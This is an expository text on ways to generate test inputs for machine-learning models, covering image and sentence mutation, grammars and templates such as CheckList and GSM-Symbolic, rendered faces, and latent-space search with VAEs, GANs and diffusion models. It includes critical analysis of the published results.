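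Weather is a natural thing to alter when testing self-driving cars. Zhu and colleagues describe DeepTest, a tool that adds rain, fog and lighting changes to road pictures. It found many errors in three leading models from a self-driving competition.

Most of these changes have an adjustable strength, which corresponds to l in the formal definition. A tester can increase the strength until the model's answer changes, then report the lowest strength that changed it. The result counts as a failure only if people could still have given the right answer, which researchers sometimes check by showing people the altered pictures.

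### Altering a sentence

Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and text has no equivalent of an image's brightness that a tester could adjust instead. For example, a test of the restaurant-review sorting program mentioned earlier might start with the seed "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude".

| Method | Altered sentence | Still clearly unfavourable? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error: missing letter | The soup was old and the waiter was rude | Yes |
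| Typing error: swapped letters | The soup was cold and the waiter was rued | Yes |
| Synonyms | The soup was chilly and the waiter was impolite | Yes |
| Synonym for the wrong sense | The soup was unfriendly and the waiter was rude | Yes, but nobody would write it |
| Masked language model | The soup was cold and the waiter was late | Yes |
| Masked language model | The soup was cold and the waiter was lovely | No |
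| Masked language model | The beer was cold and the waiter was rude | No |

Some programs imitate typing errors by dropping, doubling or swapping letters, or by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. These programs are easy to write, and readers can usually still understand text with one or two errors. Sometimes an error produces another real word, as when "cold" becomes "old", and a spelling checker run before the model would not catch it.

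To find synonyms, a program looks up each word in a thesaurus. A thesaurus lists several senses, and the program may pick the wrong one. For example, it might replace "cold" with "unfriendly" in a sentence about soup.

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. The tester hides one word of the seed, uses the model to predict likely replacements, and inserts one of them. (The replacements in the table are illustrations, not the output of a particular model.) These words usually fit the sentence better than those from a thesaurus because the model takes the context into account. But the model predicts words that are likely in the gap, and these need not have the same meaning as the original. For example, "rude" and "lovely" are both likely descriptions of a waiter. Replacing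 words that don't express an opinion can also change the meaning of a review. If "beer" replaces "soup", "cold" changes from a complaint to a compliment, and the review becomes mixed.

Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the task. Replacing "rude" with "late" leaves the review unfavourable, but it changes the correct answer to the question "What was wrong with the waiter?"

### The face-recognition experiment

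Zhu and colleagues tried their method on face recognition. They randomly picked photographs of 200 people from CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and altered each one with AttGAN, a generative model that changes one attribute of a face at a time. The 13 edits made the person bald, gave them a fringe, changed the hair to black, blond or brown, thickened the eyebrows, added glasses, changed a woman into a man, opened the mouth slightly, added or removed a moustache or beard, made the skin paler, or made the person look younger. This produced 2,600 altered pictures.

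They tested four systems: the online services of Tencent, Baidu and Face++, and SeetaFace, an open-source program that they ran on their own computer. Each system compared the altered picture with its seed and returned a similarity score from 0 to 100. The metamorphic relation required a score of at least 80. For comparison, they also ran the systems on real photographs from PubFig, a collection of pictures of about 200 public figures, using 13 photographs of each person.

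| System | Average score, altered | Average score, real | No score, altered | No score, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 99.70 | 96.38 | 85 | 17 |
| Baidu | 94.75 | 84.50 | 20 | 3 |
| Face++ | 93.03 | 86.81 | 12 | 5 |
| SeetaFace | 80.32 | 63.57 | 143 | 8 |

Zhu and colleagues considered the altered pictures close enough to the originals to be valid test cases because the pictures scored between about 80 and 99.7 on average. They also considered the results of testing with altered pictures valid because the systems' averages on altered and real photographs had a correlation of 0.99.

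The first conclusion is circular, because the evidence that the pictures are valid comes from the systems under test. If a recogniser gives a low score to a picture of a woman with thickened eyebrows, either the recogniser is at fault or AttGAN has changed more than her eyebrows, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. SeetaFace, for example, gave the eyebrow edit an average of only 67.93, while the other three systems gave it more than 91. Six of the 13 edits averaged below 80 on SeetaFace, and somebody would have to look at the pictures to find out why.

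A SeetaFace score below the pass mark of 80 is also weak evidence that anything is wrong, because SeetaFace's average for unaltered photographs of the same person was 63.57.

The correlation is high, but it rests on only four points. With so few, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.99 runs from about 0.5 to almost 1. The two tests also rank the systems slightly differently. Baidu beat Face++ by 1.7 points on the altered pictures but lost to it by 2.3 points on the real ones, so a customer choosing between them would have picked a different one depending on the test.

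Another, simpler explanation for the correlation is that each company decides what its similarity scores mean, and some may give higher scores to every pair of faces. A useless system that gave 99 to any two faces would come top or nearly top on both tests. To rule this out, a tester needs pairs of different people, which the experiment did not include. Zhu and colleagues added such pairs in the *Morphy* study.

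The averages also leave out comparisons that returned no score, which Zhu and colleagues say happened when the system found no face or lost its connection to the online service. SeetaFace needed no connection, so it must have found no face in 143 altered pictures, or 5.5 percent of the total, compared with 8 real photographs. Some of these failures may be due to the seeds and not the edits. Tencent, for example, returned no score for any of the 13 versions of one photograph. Still, a picture's validity is most in doubt when a recogniser finds no face in it, and the experiment judged validity without these pictures. Counting every missing score as zero would lower SeetaFace's average for altered pictures to 75.9, below the pass mark, but would lower the correlation only to about 0.97. Leaving out the failures therefore matters much more for the first conclusion than for the second.

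The experiment shows that the method takes little manual work, since the same 2,600 pictures worked for four systems and nobody had to label any of them by hand. The results are consistent with the altered pictures being valid, but they would look much the same if a fair number were invalid.

### Staying near the seeds

All four systems gave higher scores to the altered pictures than to the real ones, by 3 to 17 points. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets show different people. But the altered pictures were probably an easier test, because the PubFig photographs of a person vary in pose, lighting and camera, and none of the 13 edits turns the head or moves the light.

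Mutation in general explores only the surroundings of its seeds. Wan and colleagues write that fuzzing a seed tends to give a picture that is either unrealistic or much like the original, and their trial of Keeper offers some evidence. They measured how many branches of each application's code 100 test inputs could reach:

| Inputs | Image applications | Text applications |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 93.1% | 96.8% |
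| Random real inputs | 75.2% | 84.3% |
| Random real inputs with noise | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| Fuzzing without real inputs | 49.3% | 68.8% |

Adding noise to real photographs did not increase the number of branches reached overall, and shuffling the words of real tweets reduced it. The test covered only crude mutations, on code that mostly depends on what a picture shows. Such code is hard to exercise with noise because noise doesn't add a fire to a photograph without one. Altering photographs is still a good way to find some real faults, such as a recogniser failing when someone puts on glasses.

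Even so, a large number of altered inputs can give a false impression of thoroughness. The review about the soup has 33 letters, so there are 33 × 25 = 825 ways to replace one letter and 330,000 ways to replace two. All of them are about the same soup. Similarly, if a recogniser struggles with a particular face, it may well struggle with all 13 altered versions. Let n be the number of altered pictures, m the number made from each seed, and ρ the correlation between the results for two pictures from the same seed. For estimating an average score or failure rate, the pictures are worth about as much as

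n / (1 + (m - 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 2,600, m = 13 and ρ = 0.5, this is about 371. If ρ is 1, it is 200, the number of seeds.

The tester can fix this by adding more faces, but not by making more edits to each one. Zhu and colleagues likewise tell the tester to collect real examples of conditions that editing can't produce. Searching the web for photographs of a turned head in bad light works well enough for celebrities, but a company testing a recogniser on its own employees will probably have to take the photographs itself.

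## Building inputs from grammars, templates and renderers

A tester can write a program that builds inputs without seeds. The program makes random choices within a structure set by the tester, such as a shopping problem or a human head turned at some angle. These choices form a description, which the program turns into a sentence or a picture. The program can often calculate the correct answer from the description too, so nobody has to label the input.

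### A worked example

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot can work out change. The tester writes a template, meaning a text with gaps:

{name} buys {n} {things} at {p} dollars each and pays with a {b}-dollar note. How much change does {name} get?

The correct answer is b - n × p, and the question only makes sense if b is greater than n × p. The program draws n and p from the whole numbers 2 to 9, b from 20, 50 and 100, and the words from two lists.

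1. The first draw is Amira, 7 pencils, 4 dollars and a 20-dollar note. The pencils cost 28 dollars, so the program discards this draw.
2. The second draw is Tom, 6 mugs, 7 dollars and a 50-dollar note. The mugs cost 42 dollars, which meets the condition.
3. The program fills the gaps: "Tom buys 6 mugs at 7 dollars each and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does Tom get?"
4. It calculates 50 - 6 × 7 = 8 and compares this with the chatbot's answer.

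Of the 192 possible combinations of numbers, 141 meet the condition. With 20 names and 10 kinds of things, the template gives 28,200 questions with exact answers.

The condition also makes the program discard many of the draws with small notes. Although the program draws the three notes equally often, the 100-dollar note appears in 45 percent of the finished questions and the 20-dollar note in only 16 percent. If the chatbot does worse on these questions than on textbook questions, the larger numbers may be the reason.

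### Grammars

A grammar is a set of rules for building strings. Testers of ordinary software use grammars to produce inputs that pass the format checks random bytes fail. In *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025), Kirschner and Soremekun give the example of a Java function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers and takes inputs like `euclid(36,20)`. Random characters such as `8nJqQWl1HX` ran none of the function's code, while four inputs generated from a grammar, with every option equally likely, ran 64 percent of it.

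Giving each option in a grammar an equal probability can still favor some values. In this grammar, a digit is either "0" or a non-zero digit, so half of all digits are 0, and a quarter of all integers are 0. With probabilities that Kirschner and Soremekun estimated from eight ordinary inputs, an integer is 0 only about once in 280 draws. A generator that imitates ordinary inputs will therefore seldom find the function's bug, which is a division by zero when the second number is 0. The generator found the bug when they inverted the estimated probabilities, making rare options common.

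Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, applied grammars to programs that sort text by topic. A simplified version of their example grammar has these rules, in which a vertical bar separates the options:

```
S   -> NP VP
VP  -> V NP
NP  -> "John" | "Mary" | "Bob" | Det N
V   -> "saw" | "ate"
Det -> "a" | "an" | "the" | "my"
N   -> "dog" | "cat" | "cookie" | "park"
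```

To make "Mary saw my dog", the program starts with S, replaces it with NP VP, replaces NP with "Mary", and keeps replacing symbols until only words are left.

The grammar supplies sentences but not their correct topics, so the tool, OGMA, sends each sentence to two commercial classifiers and compares the sets of topics they return, A and B, using the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. If each classifier returns five topics and the sets share one, the index is 1/9, or about 0.11. OGMA reports an error when the index falls below a threshold, set between 0.1 and 0.3 in the main experiments.

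OGMA then replaces one word with another from the same rule, for example "Mary" with "Bob". If the classifiers now agree, it goes back to the earlier sentence and tries a different word. Depending on the pair of classifiers, 68 to 90 percent of OGMA's sentences produced an error, compared with 44 to 73 percent of sentences generated at random from the grammars. When OGMA did not go back to the earlier sentence, it did worse than random generation. Its advantage was largest when errors were rare. With a threshold of 0.05, 24 percent of its sentences and 4 percent of the random ones produced an error.

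Udeshi and Chattopadhyay's claim that OGMA raises no false alarms is doubtful. One reported sentence was "the monkey shot Bob", which a classifier had put under hobbies and interests. The classifiers' developers agreed that such answers were wrong and said they hadn't trained the classifiers enough on text of this kind. But it is hard to say what the right topic would be. Two classifiers can easily disagree about a sentence that has no topic, which may be why even random sentences produced so many errors.

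A sentence can also follow the grammar but be incorrect or nonsensical English. The rules above allow 96 sentences made of a name, a verb, a determiner and a noun, and 24 of them contain "an dog" or a similar error. Others make no sense, such as those in which Mary eats a park. The tester could fix the articles with an extra rule, but would need some knowledge of food to exclude sentences about eating a park.

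### Templates with known labels

If the tester sorts the words by meaning beforehand, the program can also supply the correct answer for each sentence. CheckList, a method and tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*, uses templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". The first gap takes phrases like "didn't" or "can't say I", the second takes verbs like "love" or "like", and the third takes nouns like "food" or "flight". Every combination is unfavourable, so the tester can label the template once instead of each sentence separately.

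A tester can fill the lists by giving a masked language model a sentence like "I really ___ the flight". The model returns "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative verbs. A person therefore checks each word once, which avoids the problem of a model replacing "rude" with "lovely".

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services in November 2019, along with research models including RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates, in percent.

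| Example of the template's output | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That cabin crew is extraordinary. | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |
| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 54.8 |

These figures are old, but they show why a test set of real text can be misleading. BERT, another of the research models, was right about 91.5 percent of the real film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8 percent of the time on the third template in the table. Real sentences often contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion, and the template removes them.

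Some failures came from a mismatch between the test and the model. RoBERTa failed on 81.8 percent of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but it had been trained with only positive and negative labels.

Templates are also good for detecting bias because the tester controls every word. In a reading test, Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model texts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1 percent of the time. When they swapped the names, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2 percent of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed.

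In a small trial, 18 people each had two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those who worked without help found 2.2 serious bugs on average. Those given a list of language skills to consider, such as handling negation and understanding the order of events, found 5.5. Adding the template tools raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198, but serious bugs rose only to 6.2. Each group had six people, so the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from thinking of more things to test.

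### Templates that calculate a new answer

In CheckList, all sentences from a template usually have the same label, but the template about change needs a new answer for each question. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) builds a test of this kind from 100 problems in GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems. It replaces the names and numbers with variables, lists the allowed values for each variable, and adds conditions such as divisibility so that the answers are whole numbers. It then generates 50 variants of each problem.

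A mistake in a template would give wrong answers for all its variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore had a program check that the original numbers met the template's conditions and produced the original answer. They also read ten variants of each problem and rechecked any question that fewer than two of the tested models got right.

Templates also let testers adjust a problem's difficulty. In one problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 31 dollars. A harder version lowers the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to 24 dollars. A still harder one adds a 25 percent discount on bills over 10 dollars, which brings it to 18. A separate version adds an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, but five of the last batch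 are smaller than average. The right answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
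| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solutions from their training data. The results of changing only names and numbers are weak support for this, since the performance of GPT-4o and Llama3 barely changed. Adding the irrelevant remark has a much larger effect, although some of these questions could mislead people too. One asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably wonder why the question mentions it.

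Even the smaller drops are uncertain, because the original score comes from only 100 questions. At 87 percent correct, the usual margin of error is about 6.6 points either way. The significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* treated the original score as exact. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open-weight models and analysed the results with a statistical model that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 models' scores changed significantly, and for 5 of those the change was no longer significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried.

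Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers similar but widened the ranges slightly to get enough variants that met the conditions. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms, which gives about 3.3 for 6, 7 and 50. When they allowed for this measure, half of the remaining drops were no longer significant. They did not examine the questions with added clauses or irrelevant remarks.

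Later studies suggest that stronger models have fewer of these weaknesses, although all the models in *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 problems in several ways. Distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini (2024), not in o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025). The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording.

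The newest version of the method uses templates to compare languages. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) had native speakers adapt the templates, including currencies and units, into 15 languages. Each problem keeps the same arithmetic in every language, so differences in scores are easier to attribute to the language. They estimate that, among the open-weight models they tested, one with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

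Enevoldsen and colleagues also found faults in the templates. One problem was to work out how much more likely a person was to roll a number above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The chances are 1/2 and 1/4, so the answer could be either 25 percentage points or "twice as likely", but the template counted only one of these as correct. To look for such faults, they gave 20 variants of every problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and reviewed each template on which it made a mistake. This works well with a strong model, since its mistakes on primary-school maths are quite likely to result from a faulty question.

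As with altered photographs, making more variants of each original soon adds little. If the correlation between variants of the same template is 0.5, the 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic give about as much information as 196 independent ones. Doubling the number of variants per template raises this only to 198, while doubling the number of templates raises it to 392.

### Rendered heads

For faces, the description can be a three-dimensional model of a head, from which a renderer calculates how the head looks to a camera. *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) used this method on software from IEE, which makes systems that check whether a driver is looking at the road. The software finds 27 key points on a face, such as points on the eyes and mouth.

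IEE's engineers marked the 27 points once on each head model, so the renderer can calculate their positions in any picture. For example, if the tip of the nose is 10 centimetres in front of the axis on which the head turns, a turn of 30 degrees moves it 10 × sin 30° = 5 centimetres to the side. The renderer converts this into a position in the picture and also identifies which points the head itself hides.

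Ul Haq and colleagues varied only four things: the head model, chosen from ten, and how far the head nodded, turned and tilted, each up to 30 degrees in either direction. Even if the angles are limited to whole degrees, there are about 2.3 million possible pictures. Rendering them all at 6 seconds each would take 158 days.

They measured each error as a share of the face's height or width, whichever was larger, and counted errors of 0.05 or more as severe. On a face 200 pixels high, that is 10 pixels. The software's average error on an ordinary test set was 0.018. In two-hour runs, a search that kept combining and altering the most promising descriptions found severe errors for more than 93 percent of the 27 points on average, compared with 41 percent for a random search.

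These are the percentages of key points for which a search found at least one bad picture in two hours, so they aren't failure rates. The comparison also seems to favour the guided search, which kept the best picture for each point over the whole run, while the random search made batches of 27 pictures and kept only the best batch. A random search that also kept the best picture for each point could have done better.

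Many of the errors were also unavoidable. On one head model, a point on the mouth had an average error of 0.04 when the head was upright or nodded forward by less than about 18 degrees. The average rose to 0.71 when the head was further down and turned and tilted within certain ranges. Ul Haq and colleagues rendered one of these pictures again with only the light moved and confirmed that a shadow had caused the error. It would be hard to change only the direction of a shadow in a photograph. But if a shadow hides the mouth completely, a person couldn't mark the point either, even though the renderer still supplies its correct position.

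The key points that the renderer recorded as the correct answers were sometimes slightly off, because the surface image on the head models was misaligned with the underlying shape. IEE's engineers discovered this while studying the test results.

### Redrawn digits

A tester can also start with a real picture and turn it into a description. DeepJanus, a tool by Riccio and Tonella, does this with handwritten digits. It converts the pixels into a vector drawing, which describes the pen strokes by a small number of control points. Then it moves some of the points and redraws the digit as pixels.

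Moving a control point bends a stroke, so the result still looks like handwriting. But it may also turn the digit into a different one. If the lower curve of a 5 closes, the digit looks like a 6 while the tool still counts 5 as the correct answer, so people have to check how often the original labels still fit. Riccio and Tonella say the main limitation is that the method needs a good way to describe the kind of input under test, such as curves for pen strokes.

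### Diagrams drawn by a program

Diagrams suit this method particularly well because people usually draw them from a structured description. A program can produce a valid organisation chart every time by adding boxes one at a time and connecting each new box to a randomly chosen earlier one. Flipping a coin for each possible line would almost never produce a valid chart with 20 boxes. The program can also generate a question about how many people report directly to the person in a given box, and count the answer from its list of connections.

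The order in which the program adds the boxes affects how many direct reports each one gets. The first box gets about 3.5 on average, and the last never gets any. A program that always drew the first box at the top would make charts in which the boss had unusually many direct reports.

Another simple test is to draw two zigzag lines and ask how often they cross. Each line joins three points, at the left edge, the middle and the right edge of the picture. Subtracting the second line's height from the first line's at each of these places gives three differences. The lines cross once between two neighbouring places if the differences there have opposite signs, and otherwise not at all. With differences of 3, -2 and -4, for example, they cross once.

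If the program picks all the heights at random from the same range, each of the eight patterns of signs is equally likely. Half the pictures then have one crossing, a quarter have none and a quarter have two, so a model that always answered "one" would score 50 percent. To prevent this, the program can choose the number of crossings first and then pick heights at random until they produce that number. It should also discard differences that are too small, because lines that come within a pixel of each other touch in the picture even though the calculation finds no crossing.

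In their 2024 paper *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave pictures like these to four leading models that take both images and text. Some questions were about crossing lines, overlapping circles and the rows and columns of a grid. The models averaged just under 60 percent on tasks that people find trivial, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about three-quarters right. Those models are now more than two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. A tester can easily draw new pictures for a new model, so the model can't have seen those exact pictures in training.

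### What the author didn't think of

A generator can only vary what its author put into the description. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed CheckList, spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the tested services. The team came up with roughly 30 tests, some of which covered things the researchers had not thought of, such as opinions inside hashtags like "#IHateYou". Although the team already tested its service extensively, it found bugs it hadn't known about.

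A model that passes every template may still have the fault that the templates were meant to find. Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but they concluded only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

Passing means even less if the developers have trained the model on the same templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 maths questions with one added clause. The model became slightly better at other questions with one added clause but worse at questions with two.

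Rendered pictures also differ from photographs in unintended ways, such as skin texture and camera noise. Because of these differences, a model can fail on rendered heads, or do well on them and fail on real ones. The IEE experiment doesn't show how much this matters, because the company had also trained the software on rendered heads, and Ul Haq and colleagues did not test it on photographs. They cite an earlier study of self-driving software, which found that simulated pictures could be a reliable substitute for real ones. For faces, a tester could use the renderer to find the angles at which the software begins to fail, then test it on photographs of a few real people at those angles.

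## Producing inputs with generative models

A generative model learns from examples, so nobody has to describe the input by hand, as they would for a grammar or renderer. After training on a large collection of faces, it can turn a list of random numbers into a picture of a person who doesn't exist. Researchers call this list a latent vector and the space of all such lists the latent space. With a good model, most random latent vectors, unlike random pixels, give a recognisable picture. A fuzzer can therefore make new pictures by altering the vector and running the model on it.

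### Three families of generator

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture into a latent vector, and the decoder turns the vector back into a picture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tester can then draw each number in a new vector from that bell curve, decode the vector, and usually get something like the training data. VAEs are fast, but their pictures of complicated scenes tend to be blurry.

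A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks. The generator turns a latent vector into a picture, and the discriminator classifies pictures as generated or real. The two are trained against each other. The basic design has no encoder, so the tester normally starts from a random vector rather than an existing picture. A conditional GAN also takes a label, so the tester can specify what the picture should show, such as the digit 7.

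A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, often guided by a text prompt such as "a photo of a pizza". The starting noise serves as the latent vector. Diffusion models make the most realistic pictures of the three, but they are slow.

### Searching the latent space

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, searched the latent space of a VAE for pictures that change a classifier's answer. For handwritten digits, their latent vectors had 400 numbers each. The search works like this:

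1. Pick a test picture, such as a 4, and encode it as a latent vector.
2. Make a population of vectors by adding random noise to this one.
3. Decode each vector into a picture and run the classifier on it.
4. Score each picture, with lower scores being better.
5. Keep the best vectors. Make new ones by joining the first part of one to the last part of another and adding a little noise.
6. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

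The score of a new picture i made from the seed i0 is

f(i) = ∞ if the classifier gives i and i0 the same label, and |E(i) - E(i0)| otherwise

where E is the encoder. The search therefore looks for the smallest change in latent space that changes the label. One drawback is that every picture scores infinity until the first one changes label, so at the start the search has nothing to follow. Later tools often subtract the classifier's highest score for any wrong label from its score for the expected one. If a picture gets 0.70 for "4" and 0.25 for "9", the difference is 0.45. A variant with 0.48 and 0.50 has a difference of -0.02, which counts as a failure.

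Kang and colleagues tested whether the VAE mattered by running a simpler search twice, once on pixels and once on latent vectors. Both searches started from random numbers and aimed for the same score. They did about equally well, but the pixel search produced something like static, while the latent search produced a digit.

Latent vectors also make Zhu and Bayley's midpoint search practical for images. Averaging the latent vectors of two photographs and decoding the result gives a fairly natural picture somewhere between them, rather than a double exposure.

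Pictures near a boundary are often ambiguous. One of SINVAD's could be either a 4 or a 9. For *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024), Kang and colleagues asked more than 500 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each of 800 pictures of digits and letters resembled each of two characters. SINVAD's pictures confused people more than pictures from two methods that alter pixels directly, though the difference was small to medium. They take this as evidence that the VAE's latent space matches human perception, which is reasonable. But if people can't tell whether a picture shows a 4 or a 9, a classifier that answers "9" hasn't made a mistake.

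Ambiguous pictures can still reveal a problem when the tester looks at many of them together. Kang and colleagues trained several classifiers, each with a larger share of the labels for 0 and 1 mixed up, and measured how often the search could turn one digit into the other. This rate rose early, while the error rate on the ordinary test set rose only once a large share of the labels was wrong.

A tester can use a conditional VAE, which takes a label as an input, to generate pictures whose correct label is known. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) choose a label, draw a latent vector, decode the two together, and report a failure if the classifier gives another label. Their search favours pictures that the classifier is uncertain about. It also favours vectors near the centre of the latent space, because few of the decoder's training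 examples lie further out. In a two-dimensional latent space, the point (3, 3) is about 3,000 times less likely than (1, 1), and its picture may not show anything recognisable.

*Generating Latent Space Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks* reports that, in experiments on handwritten digits and traffic signs, a guided search found up to 75 times as many failures as drawing latent vectors at random.

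### Comparing the families

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with all three families on five tasks. They made 100 starting pictures per generator and task, and dropped those the classifier already got wrong. They then ran the search for up to 250 rounds of 25 pictures each to try to change the classifier's answer. Two people chose the class that each resulting picture showed, or said it showed none.

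Each table cell lists the number of apparent failures, how many of those were valid pictures, and how many of the valid pictures also kept the intended label. The results are for the larger of two mutation sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
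| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

Of the 1,104 apparent failures, 363 (33 percent) were valid pictures that kept their label. Some of the others may have been acceptable, because a picture didn't count as valid if the two people disagreed about its validity. Counting every wrong answer as a failure would still overstate the number of real failures by up to a factor of three. With the smaller mutations, 38 percent of the apparent failures were valid and kept their label, but the search found fewer failures.

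The diffusion model did best on the more varied pictures and worst on digits. The VAE did poorly on ImageNet from the start. The classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 starting pictures of teddy bears, although these were reconstructions of real photographs.

The models that Maryam and colleagues compared differed in training data as well as design. They trained the VAEs and GANs on the tested classifier's own training data, but their diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a huge collection of web images. They then adapted it to each task and, for ImageNet, separately to teddy bears and pizzas. Some of the diffusion model's advantage may come from the extra data.

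Diffusion also takes much more computer time. A CIFAR-10 picture took 1.9 seconds with the diffusion model and less than 2 milliseconds with the GAN. If pictures are generated one at a time, the average number of rounds implies roughly 26 minutes per label-preserving failure with the diffusion model and 15 seconds with the GAN. But people had to inspect about 14 of the GAN's apparent failures to find a label-preserving one, compared with 2.4 of the diffusion model's. Which generator is more efficient therefore depends on whether people check the results.

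### Newer ways to steer a generator

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that replaces the search with training. HyNeA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a second network that can influence each step of image generation. This network has no effect at first, but HyNeA trains it for up to 2,500 steps to move the tested model's answer towards a chosen wrong one while changing the image as little as possible. The training starts again for every test case, so HyNeA needs no collection of example failures.

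Weissl and colleagues tried HyNeA on ImageNet pictures, faces and driving scenes. They report 20 to 100 percent more relevant failures than earlier generative methods in a similar time, and people rated its pictures up to 90 percent more realistic. HyNeA has to calculate how each small change in the picture affects the tested model's output. A tester can do this with a model on their own computer, but not with most commercial services.

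In HyNeA's face experiment, the starting labels came from the classifier being tested. HyNeA generates a face, records whether the classifier detects, say, glasses, and then tries to reverse that result. If the classifier missed glasses in the first picture, the "failure" could be a correct detection in the second. People therefore still need to check what the faces show.

LATTE, by contrast, takes only one step per test. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode a seed and an example from another class, called an anchor, and move 30 percent of the way from one to the other:

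z = z_seed + 0.3 × (z_anchor - z_seed)

A decoder turns z into the test picture. Each anchor gives a different direction, so one seed can produce thousands of tests. The computer can make them in large batches because no test depends on the result of another. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, LATTE changed the prediction in 6,284 of 10,000 tests, compared with 815 for SINVAD and 5,429 for Mimicry, a GAN-based tool. LATTE took 51 seconds, SINVAD 72 and Mimicry 198.

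These are changed predictions, and nobody checked whether the right answer had stayed the same. A 4 that moves 30 percent of the way towards a 9 may no longer be a clear 4. Duan and colleagues measured how far the pictures had drifted from their seeds, and LATTE's drifted least. But they measured this with DINOv2, and in *SPOOK* a few coloured dots fooled a later version of that model. The benchmark by Maryam and colleagues gives good reason to expect that many of the changed predictions were not failures.

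A prediction can also change because encoding and decoding a picture alters some details. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), which tests models that take both images and text, controls for this by encoding and decoding the seed picture first and using the result as its starting picture. It divides each picture into a 32 by 32 grid and describes every square with one of 8,192 reusable visual codes. It then replaces the most common codes with others and decodes the result. It also rewrites the text, and tests each change alone before combining them.

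In one example, a model correctly answered "brown" when asked "What color are the donuts?" It still answered correctly when the picture's shading was changed slightly or when the question was reworded as "Which color do these donuts have?" With both changes, it answered "yellow". Tests that changed only the picture or only the question would have missed this failure.

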